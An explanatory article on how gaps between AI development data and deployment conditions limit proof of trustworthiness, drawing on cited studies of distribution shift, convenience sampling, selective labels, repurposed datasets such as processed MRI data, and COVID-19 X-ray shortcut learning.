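# The gap between AI development data and real deployment conditions, and how it limits proof of trustworthiness

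## What is a deployment distribution, and why does trust depend on it?

The deployment distribution of an AI system is the range of cases it receives in real use, how often each kind of case occurs, and the correct output for each. Developers seldom know it in full. They build the system on development data, meaning all the examples they use to train, tune and test it before release, and they often collect these from wherever they are easy to get. Researchers call any difference between the distribution of the development data and the deployment distribution a *distribution shift*. A shift can make a system perform worse. It also weakens the evidence about the system, because a test on one mix of cases may be a poor guide to performance on another. This weaker evidence is a problem for anyone deciding whether to trust the system, even if the drop in performance turns out to be small.

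### Two testers and one classifier

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses a small example that contains most of the statistics needed here. A company sells a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into classes, in this example photographs into "dog" and "cat". The developers supplied a *training set* of labelled photographs, and an algorithm adjusted the program's internal numbers until it sorted as many of them correctly as possible. Because nobody wrote the sorting rules by hand, an engineer can't find and repair a faulty line when the finished program mistakes a cat for a dog. Some errors will always remain, so it makes sense for a customer to ask how often they happen. The share of wrong answers is the *failure rate*, and the share of correct answers is the *accuracy*.

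The customer wants to use the classifier in Germany. The *population* is then every photograph of a dog or cat that the customer's cameras will take there, and the *distribution* is the way this population divides up: so many dogs, so many cats, so many kittens in bad light. Nobody can check the whole population, so a tester collects a *sample*, called the *test set*, of photographs that played no part in training. A draw is *random* if chance alone, with known probabilities, settles which photograph comes next. Draws are *independent* if picking one photograph has no effect on the chances of the others. (A hundred frames of the same cat on the same sofa are not a hundred independent draws.)

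A company promises that its product classifies photographs of cats and dogs with 90% accuracy. Its long record on the market shows that it is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A customer hires two experienced testers, who pick 1,000 photographs each. The first picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and can expect 855 + 85 = 940 correct answers, or 94%. The second picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and can expect 95 + 765 = 860, or 86%. The first tester passes the product and the second fails it, although both counted correctly. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and on that mix the accuracy is 90.7%.

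If $c$ is the share of cats, the accuracy is

$$0.95\,c + 0.85\,(1-c) = 0.85 + 0.10\,c,$$

so the promise of 90% is true wherever cats make up at least half of the photographs and false everywhere else. More testing of the same sort would not help. A million photographs in the first tester's mix would give 94% again, with more decimal places. A score is a fact about a model and a mix of cases together, and it changes when either of them does.

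Even the 90.7% depends on Wiesbrock's assumption that cats and dogs appear in photographs in the same ratio as they do in Germany's animal population. People walk dogs on the street but seldom walk cats, so a camera over a shop door would probably record many more dogs than cats, and the promise would fail for that customer.

### What a test score estimates

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out when a test score can stand in for the failure rate. Write $f$ for the model, $x_i$ for the $i$-th test photograph and $y_i$ for its correct label, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The tester measures the *empirical error*, the average over the $n$ test cases, while the customer wants the *expected error*, the average over the whole distribution:

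$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big), \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

The first quantity is a valid estimate of the second if three conditions hold. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out testing on training photographs. The test cases must all be drawn independently from the same distribution. There must also be enough test cases. The estimate's typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of test cases (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021), so using four times as many photographs halves the error.

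The phrase "one identical distribution" does not refer to the place where the customer will use the system. Suppose Wiesbrock's testers had each drawn at random from a different archive of pet pictures, one full of cats and the other full of dogs. Both would have met every condition, and each would have had a sound estimate of the error rate on their own archive. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark score alone as, at best, a measurement relative to its dataset and task. Any broader conclusion requires an argument for further assumptions.

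Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Five reasons against assuming a data-generating distribution in Machine Learning*, argue that no "true distribution" exists, and that what is taken for one depends on the population and time period chosen. In one of their examples, only three people in a population of millions share a very favourable financial profile, and two of them happen to default on a loan. Few lenders would treat two thirds as the real risk for the next such applicant. Höltgen and Williamson propose reasoning about finite populations of actual cases instead, and they show that classical learning theory still holds almost unchanged.

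The practical problem remains despite their objection, which makes it more precise. The classifier's failure rate over all the photographs that certain cameras take in a certain year is a definite number, whether or not those photographs are drawn from an abstract distribution. But someone has to specify the cameras and the year, and then find out what those cameras photograph.

### Reliable in fact, and reliable as far as anyone can show

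Engineers working on safety-critical software met this problem long before modern machine learning. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) distinguished building a sufficiently dependable system from validating it, which means gaining confidence that it has reached the required level. They argued that validation was more often the task beyond the state of the art. They also insisted that a program's reliability always means its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system fails far more often at some sites than at others, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that its basic message still held. They now put more weight on confidence, because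 doubts about the assumptions and evidence behind a claim about a failure probability mean that nobody can be certain it is true.

A system can be reliable even when an outsider lacks the evidence to confirm it. The dog-and-cat classifier meets its promised accuracy on the German mix, yet a customer who has read only the second tester's report has good grounds to send it back. *Demonstrable trustworthiness* is the part of a system's reliability that evidence can show to an outsider, and it depends on what the outsider knows about the cases as well as on the system. If the customer accepts the 95% and 85% figures but doesn't know the mix, they can conclude only that the accuracy is between 85% and 95%, which is not enough to establish the promised accuracy. If they then learn that cats make up between 50% and 65% of the photographs, the range narrows to between 90% and 91.5%, which is enough,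 with no change to the classifier and no further testing.

Knowledge of the deployment distribution limits what anyone can show about a system. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) give the strongest version of this thesis in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a position paper on European regulation. They compare an AI system to a vegetable knife that its makers developed on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. The knife fails on one variety of apple, squashes crooked cucumbers and hardly works outside the kitchen. They say the useful question is how likely it is to fail while someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe, and that the answer would probably be different for a commercial kitchen or a household in China. Trust in an AI system therefore requires a description of its domain precise enough to draw random cases from, minimum performance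 requirements that reflect the risks, and a test on fresh random cases about which no information has leaked into development.

Nessler and colleagues write that a trustworthy system differs from a careless one "exclusively" in how precisely its domain is defined and in having passed statistical tests on that domain. This is too strong as a claim about actual reliability, because a carelessly assembled system may happen to fail very rarely, but it is much more plausible as a claim about what an outsider has reason to believe.

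Some accuracy claims hold even if the customer doesn't know how often each class appears. A customer who didn't know the mix of dogs and cats could still rely on 85%, the accuracy on the worse of the two classes. But this assumes that the animals in front of the cameras resemble those used to measure the 95% and 85% accuracies. If the German cameras work at night and the company measured those accuracies by day, the customer can't rely on the 85% either.

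### How a distribution can shift

*Dive into Deep Learning* sorts distribution shifts by what changes and what stays fixed.

In *covariate shift*, the frequency of different inputs changes while the correct output for each input stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs may later have to sort cartoons of them. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the training set contained no cartoons.

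In *label shift*, the outcomes change in frequency, but each outcome still produces the same kinds of input. For example, a program that infers illness from symptoms will see more patients with flu in winter. Flu causes the same fever and cough as in summer, but the program should now treat a fever as more likely to be flu. The disagreement between Wiesbrock's two testers is also a case of label shift, since the share of cats differs while the accuracy on cats stays the same.

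*Concept shift* is a change in which output is correct for a given input. For example, the usual name for a soft drink varies across the United States, so the right translation of a sentence that mentions one depends on the region. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the meanings of job titles also change over time.

No method can guarantee anything without some assumption about which of these changes can occur, and how far. In the textbook's extreme case, the photographs stay exactly as they were but all the labels swap, so that every "cat" is now a "dog". A classifier that was perfect before the swap is now always wrong, and someone who looked only at the incoming photographs would notice nothing. The definition of a deployment distribution therefore has to include the correct outputs, because even a complete record of the inputs would not determine the system's failure rate.

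Deploying a system can also cause the shift. Suppose a lender's model learns that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants notice, and soon they all wear Oxfords but are no more creditworthy than before. No earlier test could have sampled this new distribution, because it did not exist until the lender used the model.

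### Two meanings of "representative"

The usual answer is that test data should be representative, but the word has at least two meanings, which favor different samples. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) describes *coverage*, where the sample contains every relevant kind, like Noah's Ark, and *proportionality*, where each kind has the same share as in the population, like a miniature train set. Wiesbrock's testers both had coverage of dogs and cats but lacked proportionality, which is why they reported 94% and 86%.

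Wiesbrock demands both coverage and proportionality, and calls proportionality a new requirement that came with machine learning. But Littlewood and Strigini already required in 1993 that test cases statistically represent the inputs in operation whenever a tester wants to predict reliability. People who build AI datasets do seem to mostly mean coverage when they call data representative. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two leading conferences in 2021, NeurIPS and ICCV. Coverage appeared in 61% of the NeurIPS papers and 84% of the ICCV papers, and the proportional miniature in only 14% and 31%. In 9% and 6%, the papers simply asserted that their data were representative.

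To see how the choice of sample affects a model's predictions, they ran an experiment on US Census data. They used simple linear models and records of 195,665 people in California to predict the logarithm of a person's income from nine characteristics, such as age, education and weekly working hours. They trained one model on a miniature of the state, which had the right proportions of each combination of age group, sex and race. They trained another on a coverage sample of the same size, in which people had a higher chance of selection if the data contained fewer people like them. They tested both models on Californians they had held back from training.

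The miniature won at home. Its mean squared error was 0.7915, practically the same as the 0.7912 from a model trained on five times as much data, against 0.8321 for the coverage sample. The coverage model did better on fairness: a measure of the gap between White and Native American residents in predicted income fell from 0.2401 to 0.1637, and a measure that takes true income into account fell from 0.0017 to 0.0010. (Both measures would be zero for a model that predicted the same income for everyone, so part of the gain in fairness may be the loss of accuracy under another name.)

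Outside California, the coverage model did better than the representative one in 41 of 50 places (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico), with an average improvement of 4%. Training on Massachusetts data instead gave the same pattern. This is probably because a sample that matches California's population doesn't match the population of other places. People who are rare in California are common somewhere else, and the coverage sample gave the model more examples of them. How much coverage raises the error in California also depends on the sampling method. A different method of spreading the sample raised it only to 0.7989, with a correspondingly small gain in fairness.

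A developer who does not know where a model will be used has a reason to train for coverage, but needs different data to measure the model's error. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard could report the error in California because they had held back a random fifth of the California records, and the errors elsewhere because they had data from every other state. A coverage sample of Californians could not have supplied those figures.

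Proportionality quickly becomes unattainable as more characteristics are considered. Age group, sex and race made 54 combinations. Adding the five other yes-or-no characteristics in the data would make 1,728, with an average of about 18 people per combination in a sample of 31,306. Native Americans were only 0.9% of the Californians. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard conclude that "it is practically impossible to make guarantees of representativeness" when there are many attributes or the population is imperfectly understood. They advise developers to evaluate on several datasets and to keep monitoring a system once it is in use.

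## How does convenience sampling make development data unrepresentative?

Few developers draw a random sample from the setting where their system will be used. Most use data that are easy to get, which gives them a *convenience sample*, where each case's chance of being included is unknown. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, quotes a data scientist as saying, "if it is available to us, we ingest it".

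A chest X-ray reaches a public dataset only if the patient saw a doctor, the doctor ordered the scan, the hospital archived the image and agreed to share it, someone established the diagnosis, and the people who cleaned the data kept it. Every step excludes some cases, which usually have something in common.

### Hospitals and patients

A hospital needs scanners, staff and a digital archive before it can share imaging data. Regions that scan many patients and do a lot of research therefore supply the data, and a model may perform worse in regions that do little of either. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this *activity bias* in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*.

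*Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) summarizes an audit of American data that the three researchers published in JAMA. The audit covered 74 papers from 2015 to 2019 that used US patients to train deep-learning algorithms (neural networks with many layers) for diagnostic tasks. Of these, 56 used at least one group of patients from an identifiable state. California appeared in 22 of the 56, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14. Pennsylvania came next with five, and 34 states did not appear. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers' institute, 71% of the studies with a known location used patients from the three leading states, and about 60% used patients from nowhere else. About a fifth of Americans live in those three states. The audit counted studies and didn't measure how well the algorithms work elsewhere, which would require data from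 patients in other states.

More recent audits still find data heavily concentrated in wealthier countries, but they count different things, so they can't show a trend. In 2026, *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* covered 171 studies with 209,772 patients. Of the 164 studies that gave a location, 47 drew their patients from China and 31 from the United States. High-income and upper-middle-income countries supplied 95.1% of the patient groups, and low-income countries supplied none. Even within China and the United States, most patients came from richer areas. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that published tests of commercial eye-imaging products used 192 datasets, only a quarter of which came from low- and middle-income countries.

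Many studies use only one hospital's past records. In *A Systematic Review of the Clinical Impact of Implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers endoscopy of the throat and upper airway, 78.3% of the studies came from a single center and 92.8% used only retrospective data. Qi, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe much of the cancer literature similarly in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*.

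Hospital records also leave out people who never came to the hospital, or came late. Drukker and colleagues point out that some groups may have sought care for COVID-19 later than others, so their illness was more advanced by the first scan, and that other patients may have had no CT scan. Readers of a study often can't tell who is missing. Of the 390 clinical AI studies in *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, 84% gave no ethnic breakdown and 31% gave no figures on gender.

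### What people post online

Developers of vision and language systems take most of their data from the internet, where content is unevenly distributed across countries. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) studied ImageNet and Open Images, two collections of web photographs that many developers use to train image classifiers. They estimated each picture's country from its web address and the surrounding text. About 45% of the pictures they could locate in ImageNet came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. In Open Images, where they located about 2 million of 9 million pictures, the American share was 32%, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. The located pictures may differ from the rest, but only a very unusual pattern of missing locations could hide a large Chinese or Indian share.

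Researchers asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label these pictures as chain mail.

Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Where Do Images Come From?*, using three newer collections of captioned images of the kind that companies use to train image generators. They chose captions that mention one of 20 common things, such as a house, a car or a flag, and used a language model to infer the country. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the images they could locate. Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounted for 3.8%, and South America for 1.8%. A country's share of the images correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82).

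For eight of the things pictured, a country's share of the pictures could be compared with its share of the real houses, cars or beaches. On average, the picture share was less than two thirds of the real share for 34% of countries, and more than one and a half times the real share for 32%. Part of the skew comes from using English captions. With Spanish captions, South America's share of the pictures was 26.4%.

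More than half of the English captions named no place, rising to over 80% for kitchens and living rooms. People probably mention where a beach is more often than where their own kitchen is, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. They also depend on the method. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched captions for the names of countries and major cities, and in one collection Iceland ranked first, just ahead of the United States. Basu and colleagues ranked the United States and the United Kingdom highest in the same collection. But both audits found that rich economies dominate, as Shankar and colleagues had found nine years earlier.

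Nayeem and Rafiei also examined 11 text *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions for comparing language models. They searched for spellings, dates, times and units that reveal a national convention. American forms made up between 62% of the matches (in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions) and 94% (in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness). Without spelling, American forms still had a majority in eight of the 11. Such habits can affect scores. When Nayeem and Rafiei rewrote correct answers to DROP, a reading test, in another spelling or date format, the official exact-match score fell from 100% to 33%. (The drop has a wide margin of error, from 36 to 92 percentage points.)

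The same audit covered the documentation of the 11 benchmarks and five image collections. The documentation for all 16 recorded where their contents came from in a form that others could inspect. It also mentioned the intended users or uses, but never specified them in a form that anyone could check against the data.

### Cases without a label

Training and testing usually require the correct output for each case, but often an earlier decision determined whether anyone could observe it. A bank learns whether a customer repays a loan only if it grants one, and a court learns whether a defendant would have skipped the trial only if the judge released the defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses both examples to explain this problem, called *selective labels*. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists others from laboratory testing,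 child welfare, hiring, tax and financial auditing, and wildlife conservation.

If $s$ is the share of cases whose outcome somebody observed, the failure rate over all cases is

$$R(f) = s\,R_{\text{seen}}(f) + (1-s)\,R_{\text{unseen}}(f).$$

A test can estimate only $R_{\text{seen}}$. A larger test estimates it more precisely and adds nothing about $R_{\text{unseen}}$.

A lender that is willing to lose money can measure how the borrowers it normally approves differ from its applicants as a whole by approving some applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had granted 39,579 loans in the ordinary way and approved another 1,967 applications at random, including some that it would normally have turned down. In the random sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind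 on their payments, compared with 39% of those with ordinary loans.

A lending model has to score everyone who applies, so testing it only on previously accepted customers can mislead. Kozodoi and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). The true AUC was about 0.80, but estimates from accepted customers were off by about 0.12 and were too optimistic. The error was much larger in a simulation, where a test on accepted customers predicted that 1.4% of the loans granted with the model's help would go bad, and the actual figure was 21%.

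Some outcomes can't be observed, however much anyone spends. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict whether a patient will recover after a cardiac arrest if treatment continues. Of 2,497 patients, 1,429 had no usable outcome because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or because something else, such as organ failure, had cut the recovery short. Suppose a model is right about 90% of the other 1,068. Its accuracy over all the patients could then be anything from 38% to 96%, depending on how often it is right about the 1,429.

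Developers have sometimes counted deaths after doctors stopped treatment as failures to recover. A model trained on those labels largely learns to predict when doctors will stop treatment. Shen and colleagues instead used three to five experts' estimates of each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Models that were about equally good at ranking patients with known outcomes gave quite different probabilities for patients whose treatment was stopped, and bringing a model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. The experts may also be wrong, so these results can't settle which model is best, but they show that testing only on known outcomes can hide large differences between models.

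### Cleaning and clear-cut cases

Before release, the people who build a dataset usually discard images they consider unusable, ambiguous or irrelevant. Rules that seem purely technical can remove a particular kind of case. Drukker and colleagues give the example of excluding chest X-rays taken with portable machines. Hospitals tend to use those machines for sicker patients, so the rule removes many of the most severe cases.

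When several people label the same image, a dataset's builders must decide how much agreement to require. Paullada and colleagues describe an attempt to rebuild ImageNet using its original procedure and photographs from the same period. The new dataset differed from the original, mainly because of how its builders combined the annotators' answers, and changing the required level of agreement produced vastly different datasets. A strict requirement favors images that almost everyone recognizes immediately.

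Medical researchers use the term *spectrum bias* for the error that arises when a test contains a different range of easy and difficult cases from practice. With too many clear-cut cases, the accuracy comes out too high. Take the dog-and-cat classifier from the previous section, and suppose that its 95% accuracy on cats consists of 99% on clear pictures and 59% on unclear ones, in a test where nine out of ten pictures were clear. At a customer's site where only six out of ten are clear, its accuracy on cats would be

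$$0.6 \times 99\% + 0.4 \times 59\% = 83\%.$$

The choice of cases can change how well a test appears to perform. Qi and colleagues list a 2020 study of a cancer blood test in 2,482 people with cancer and 4,207 without. For cancers in stages I to III, the test detected 67.3% of cases among 12 types chosen in advance, but only 43.9% among all types. A reader who saw only the first figure would expect too much of the test in general use. Comparing people known to have a disease with people known not to have it can have a similar effect, because such studies tend to leave out people with a suspicious finding but no firm diagnosis.

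Uneven exclusions make the task even easier. Drukker and colleagues also warn about researchers excluding people with a second illness only if they don't have the disease in question. The model then never has to tell the two illnesses apart.

### How old the data are

Development data describe the past, sometimes a fairly distant one. Drukker and colleagues note that a model trained on COVID-19 patients from 2020, when there were few effective treatments, might predict poorly for patients in 2022, many of whom had been vaccinated or had caught a different variant. Data collected in 2020 could not have included these later cases, however thorough the collection.

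Some labels also take years to obtain. One model on Qi and colleagues' list predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer within five years, so researchers can't label a mammogram as clear until five years after it was taken. Convenience adds to the delay because researchers like to use datasets that others already know. *Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection* reports that researchers still made substantial use of the long-established collections MIAS and DDSM in 2025. Outsiders often can't find out how old the data is. Only 54% of the eye-imaging datasets came with a stated collection period.

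### Why a held-back test set has the same bias

Developers usually pick their test set at random, but only from data they have already collected. If that data includes no pictures taken at night, the test set won't have any either.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) makes a general argument against held-back test sets, based on how image datasets are built. Builders typically choose a list of classes, decide how many pictures each class needs, and then collect them from search engines or take them themselves. Survey statisticians call this *quota sampling*. It gives reliable estimates only under demanding assumptions, including that selection within each class is close to random and that images with no chance of being selected resemble the rest. For a dataset collected from the web, the images with no chance of selection include any that nobody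 put online. The dataset contains no evidence about such images, so its builders can't check the second assumption from the data.

Early comparisons in opinion research found that good quota samples and random samples gave similar results, but many people chosen for the random samples had refused to answer. When researchers achieved higher response rates, the two methods gave different results. A larger sample doesn't correct for non-random selection. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was about as accurate as a random sample of 10. For an AI model, the error depends on how strongly a case's chance of being selected correlates with the model's chance of getting it right, and more cases of the same sort don't change that correlation.

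Goldman and Tsotsos allow for exceptions. A tester who collects every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year can treat them as a random sample for that hospital, as long as its X-rays change little from year to year. To apply the result to other hospitals, the tester has to assume their X-rays are similar. Goldman and Tsotsos also limit their argument to uses where someone must show that the failure rate is below a set threshold.

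The argument is sound within those limits, but the paper goes too far in concluding that there is "little statistical foundation" for held-back test sets. A held-back set can reveal that a model has merely memorized its training examples. The paper also defines the population as every image the model could possibly receive, which nobody could sample. A customer with six fixed cameras has a much smaller population and can pick frames from those cameras at random, much as the hospital can with its X-rays. The objection is strongest against tests that developers run before they know who the customers are.

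### Convenience data can still be good for training

Systems trained on convenience data often work well, because the relation between inputs and correct outputs can be the same in a skewed sample as in the population. Kozodoi and colleagues note that some common models, such as logistic regression, need no correction if a lender based its past decisions only on information that the model also has. In their experiment on the Monedo data, a model trained only on accepted customers reached an AUC of 0.798 on the random sample. Of the nine ways they tried to correct the training data, five did worse overall than no correction, and the best raised the AUC only to 0.817.

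A developer can defend conveniently sampled training data by showing that the finished model passes a sound test, but that defence doesn't work for a test that is supposed to estimate a failure rate. If the test cases were chosen badly, the estimate is unreliable, and nobody will notice until the system is in use. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, biased training data raised the share of bad loans by about six percentage points, while biased test data understated that share by nearly 20. For an average loan of $375, and assuming that the lender loses half of the money when a borrower defaults, they estimated that correcting the training data was worth $2.97 in profit per loan and correcting the evaluation was worth $29.27. They could confirm how far off the ordinary tests were only because Monedo had lent to 1,967 people without looking at their scores, about 1,300 of whom had fallen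 behind on their payments.

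## What goes wrong when a dataset is reused for a new purpose?

A *repurposed dataset* is one that somebody collected or processed for one purpose and somebody else uses to train or test a system for another. Its makers may have chosen the cases carefully, but with a different question in mind. *The Lean Data Scientist* (Shani, Zarecki and Shahaf, 2022) mentions researchers who trained a humor detector on television sitcoms, using the recorded laughter to label the jokes.

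Suppose a company wants to use that program on office email. The population has changed, because colleagues don't write in scripted lines. The label doesn't quite mean what the company needs, because a laugh on the soundtrack marks a line that the producers wanted people to find funny. Sound editors may also have added or moved laughs before the broadcast, and the file wouldn't show it. If the program ignores a funny line where the soundtrack was silent, the test counts that as a correct answer, but the company would count it as an error.

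When a dataset is reused, a single mismatch with the new purpose can make a test misleading. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a US government test set for face recognition that contains photographs from an archive of Mexican visa applications. Researchers have used it to evaluate face recognition in general, although few cameras in shops or streets take pictures like visa photos. Testing a new language model on old public chat logs raises the same problem. ImageNet's problem is its labels. Paullada and colleagues explain that annotators mostly confirmed that a given object was visible somewhere in a picture, and each picture got a single label. The label may therefore name something in the background, in which case a program that correctly names the main object gets no credit.

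### How often researchers borrow datasets

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) counted how often machine-learning papers use datasets built for another task. They used Papers With Code, a public catalog that links papers to datasets, to compare the task each dataset was built for with the task of the paper that used it. The count covered 960 datasets, 20,747 papers and 133 tasks, such as face recognition. In the median task, 57.8% of dataset uses involved a dataset built for another task. The median was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language processing. In image generation, only 7.5% of papers evaluated their models on datasets built for image generation.

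In the median task, 62.5% of the different datasets in use had been built for that task, but researchers used them less than the borrowed ones. Datasets from just twelve institutions also accounted for more than half of all uses in the catalog. A fault in a popular dataset can therefore affect many results at once.

Koch and colleagues don't regard borrowing as a fault in itself. Their figures include both researchers who add new labels to old pictures and those who use a dataset unchanged. The catalog data date from June 2021, and newer counts cover single fields. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found that 116 of 172 open datasets in research on students' learning (67.4%) had appeared before, but this includes datasets reused for their original purpose. *Dataset Collections* (2026) looked for hidden overlap between public collections of 3D medical scans. It used about 526,000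 *perceptual hashes*, short codes that are similar for images that look similar, and found widespread reuse. If two collections share scans, a developer who trains on one and tests on the other may wrongly think the test is independent.

### Scanner images turned back into "raw" measurements

The clearest measurement of how hidden data processing affects test results comes from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) examines algorithms that make MRI scans faster.

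An MRI scanner measures how strongly each of many wave patterns, from broad to fine, appears in the image, and stores the results in a grid called *k-space*. The center of the grid holds the broad patterns, which give the overall shapes, and the outer parts hold the fine detail. A calculation called the Fourier transform converts the grid into a picture, or a picture back into a grid. Measuring the whole grid takes a long time, so engineers want to measure only some of the points and use an algorithm to reconstruct the picture from them.

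Developing such an algorithm takes thousands of complete grids. Few public databases contain them, but many contain finished images released for other tasks, such as outlining organs. Researchers often download these images, convert them back into grids and treat the result as raw data. They then delete most of the points to imitate a fast scan, run the algorithm and compare its image with the downloaded one.

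The scanner's software has already altered the image. Many commercial scanners surround the measured grid with zeros before computing the image. This *zero-padding* adds pixels but no information. The software also combines the signals from several receiver coils in a way that keeps only their strength. As a result, a researcher who converts the image back finds artificial values where the zeros used to be. The new grid looks like one large, complete measurement, although only its center corresponds to the grid the scanner measured.

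Suppose a scanner measured 100 by 100 points and padded them to 200 by 200. A researcher keeps 17% of these 40,000 points, or 6,800, and reports a scan six times as fast as a full one. But researchers usually keep more points near the center, where all the real measurements are. Shimron and colleagues found that, with twofold padding, a pattern that weakly favored the center kept 24% of the real points, and one that strongly favored it kept 38%. The algorithm would then get 2,400 or 3,800 real points, instead of the 1,700 it would get in a fair test at the reported speed. The true speed-up would be 4.1 or 2.6 instead of 6.

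They next measured the effect on the algorithms' error. They started with real raw measurements of knees, so they knew what the unprocessed data looked like, and added the processing themselves. They trained and tested three kinds of algorithm, including a neural network, separately on each version of the data. Twofold padding lowered the measured error by 26% to 42%, depending on the algorithm and the sampling pattern, even though none of the algorithms had become better at reconstructing a real fast scan.

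The test couldn't reveal this because the reference picture had gone through the same processing. Write $x$ for the unprocessed image, $P(x)$ for the processed version in the database and $\hat x$ for the algorithm's reconstruction. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the researcher wants the first of these errors and computes the second:

$$E_{\text{wanted}} = \lVert \hat x - x \rVert, \qquad E_{\text{measured}} = \lVert \hat x - P(x) \rVert .$$

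The database contains only the processed images $P(x)$, not the originals $x$. The algorithm's input and the reference image used to score its output both come from $P(x)$, so any detail that the processing removed is missing from both, and the algorithm's score doesn't drop for leaving it out. Testing on a random held-out part of the database doesn't reveal the problem, because those images have been through the same scanner software.

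JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save storage space, had a similar effect. In one example with the default setting, the neural network's error was 30% lower than on uncompressed data, though the two reconstructions looked alike. Under heavy compression, the pictures looked worse, yet the measured error fell by 15% to 67% across the tests.

When Shimron and colleagues applied the trained networks to unprocessed scans, the performance of a network trained on padded data dropped by 47%. Its images of the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee, were blurred and lacked some fine details.

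Researchers sometimes reply that they only want to know which algorithm is better, and that the same processing affects all of them. Shimron and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be useful, but point out that people also compare speed-ups across papers. If one group claims a tenfold speed-up when the true figure is twofold, more careful groups will find it harder to publish.

Their results give another reason for doubt, because processing can change how algorithms rank. When the algorithms received half of the grid points from uncompressed data, the neural network had an error of 0.0064 and compressed sensing, an older method, had 0.0091. On heavily compressed data, compressed sensing had the lower error, 0.0030 against 0.0036. This was the most extreme compression they tried, so rankings may well stay the same under milder processing, but nobody can know that without checking.

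### Chest X-rays in the COVID-19 pandemic

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers wanted to train programs to recognize the disease on chest X-rays. For examples of people without it, they often used collections that predated it. The University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2*, a news release about a 2021 review by Michael Roberts and colleagues, reports that several training sets used X-rays of adults as the examples with COVID-19 and X-rays of children as the examples without it. A model could do well on such data just by telling children from adults.

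*Analyzing inter-reader variability affecting deep ensemble learning for COVID-19 detection* describes a public collection of 5,856 X-rays of children aged one to five from a hospital in Guangzhou, some with pneumonia and some with normal lungs. The healthy children are suitable controls for a study of pneumonia in small children, but not for a study that compares them with adults who have a different disease.

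Other studies used what the reviewers called "Frankenstein datasets", public collections that had merged and changed over time, so nobody could reproduce the original results. Merging can also easily put copies of one X-ray in both the training set and the test set.

The review covered papers from January to early October 2020. It found 2,212 studies, of which 415 remained after a first screening and 62 after a quality check. None of the 62 models was of potential clinical use. Reused data were only part of the reason, since many studies also had too few images, incomplete reporting or no radiologist on the team.

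DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a typical dataset of this kind to find out what a model learns from it. Their positive examples were 408 X-rays that others had gathered from scientific articles and websites, and their negative examples were 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis, even if it was medically irrelevant.

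A neural network trained on these images did well on held-back images from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. It relied partly on arrows, the position of the patient's shoulders, and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. When DeGrave and colleagues gave an image the style of marker more common in the positive set, the network gave a higher probability of COVID-19.

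The drop remained when they counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the Spanish X-rays might simply have been harder to classify. Pictures in scientific articles tend to show obvious signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of the Spanish patients might have had nothing visible on their X-rays.

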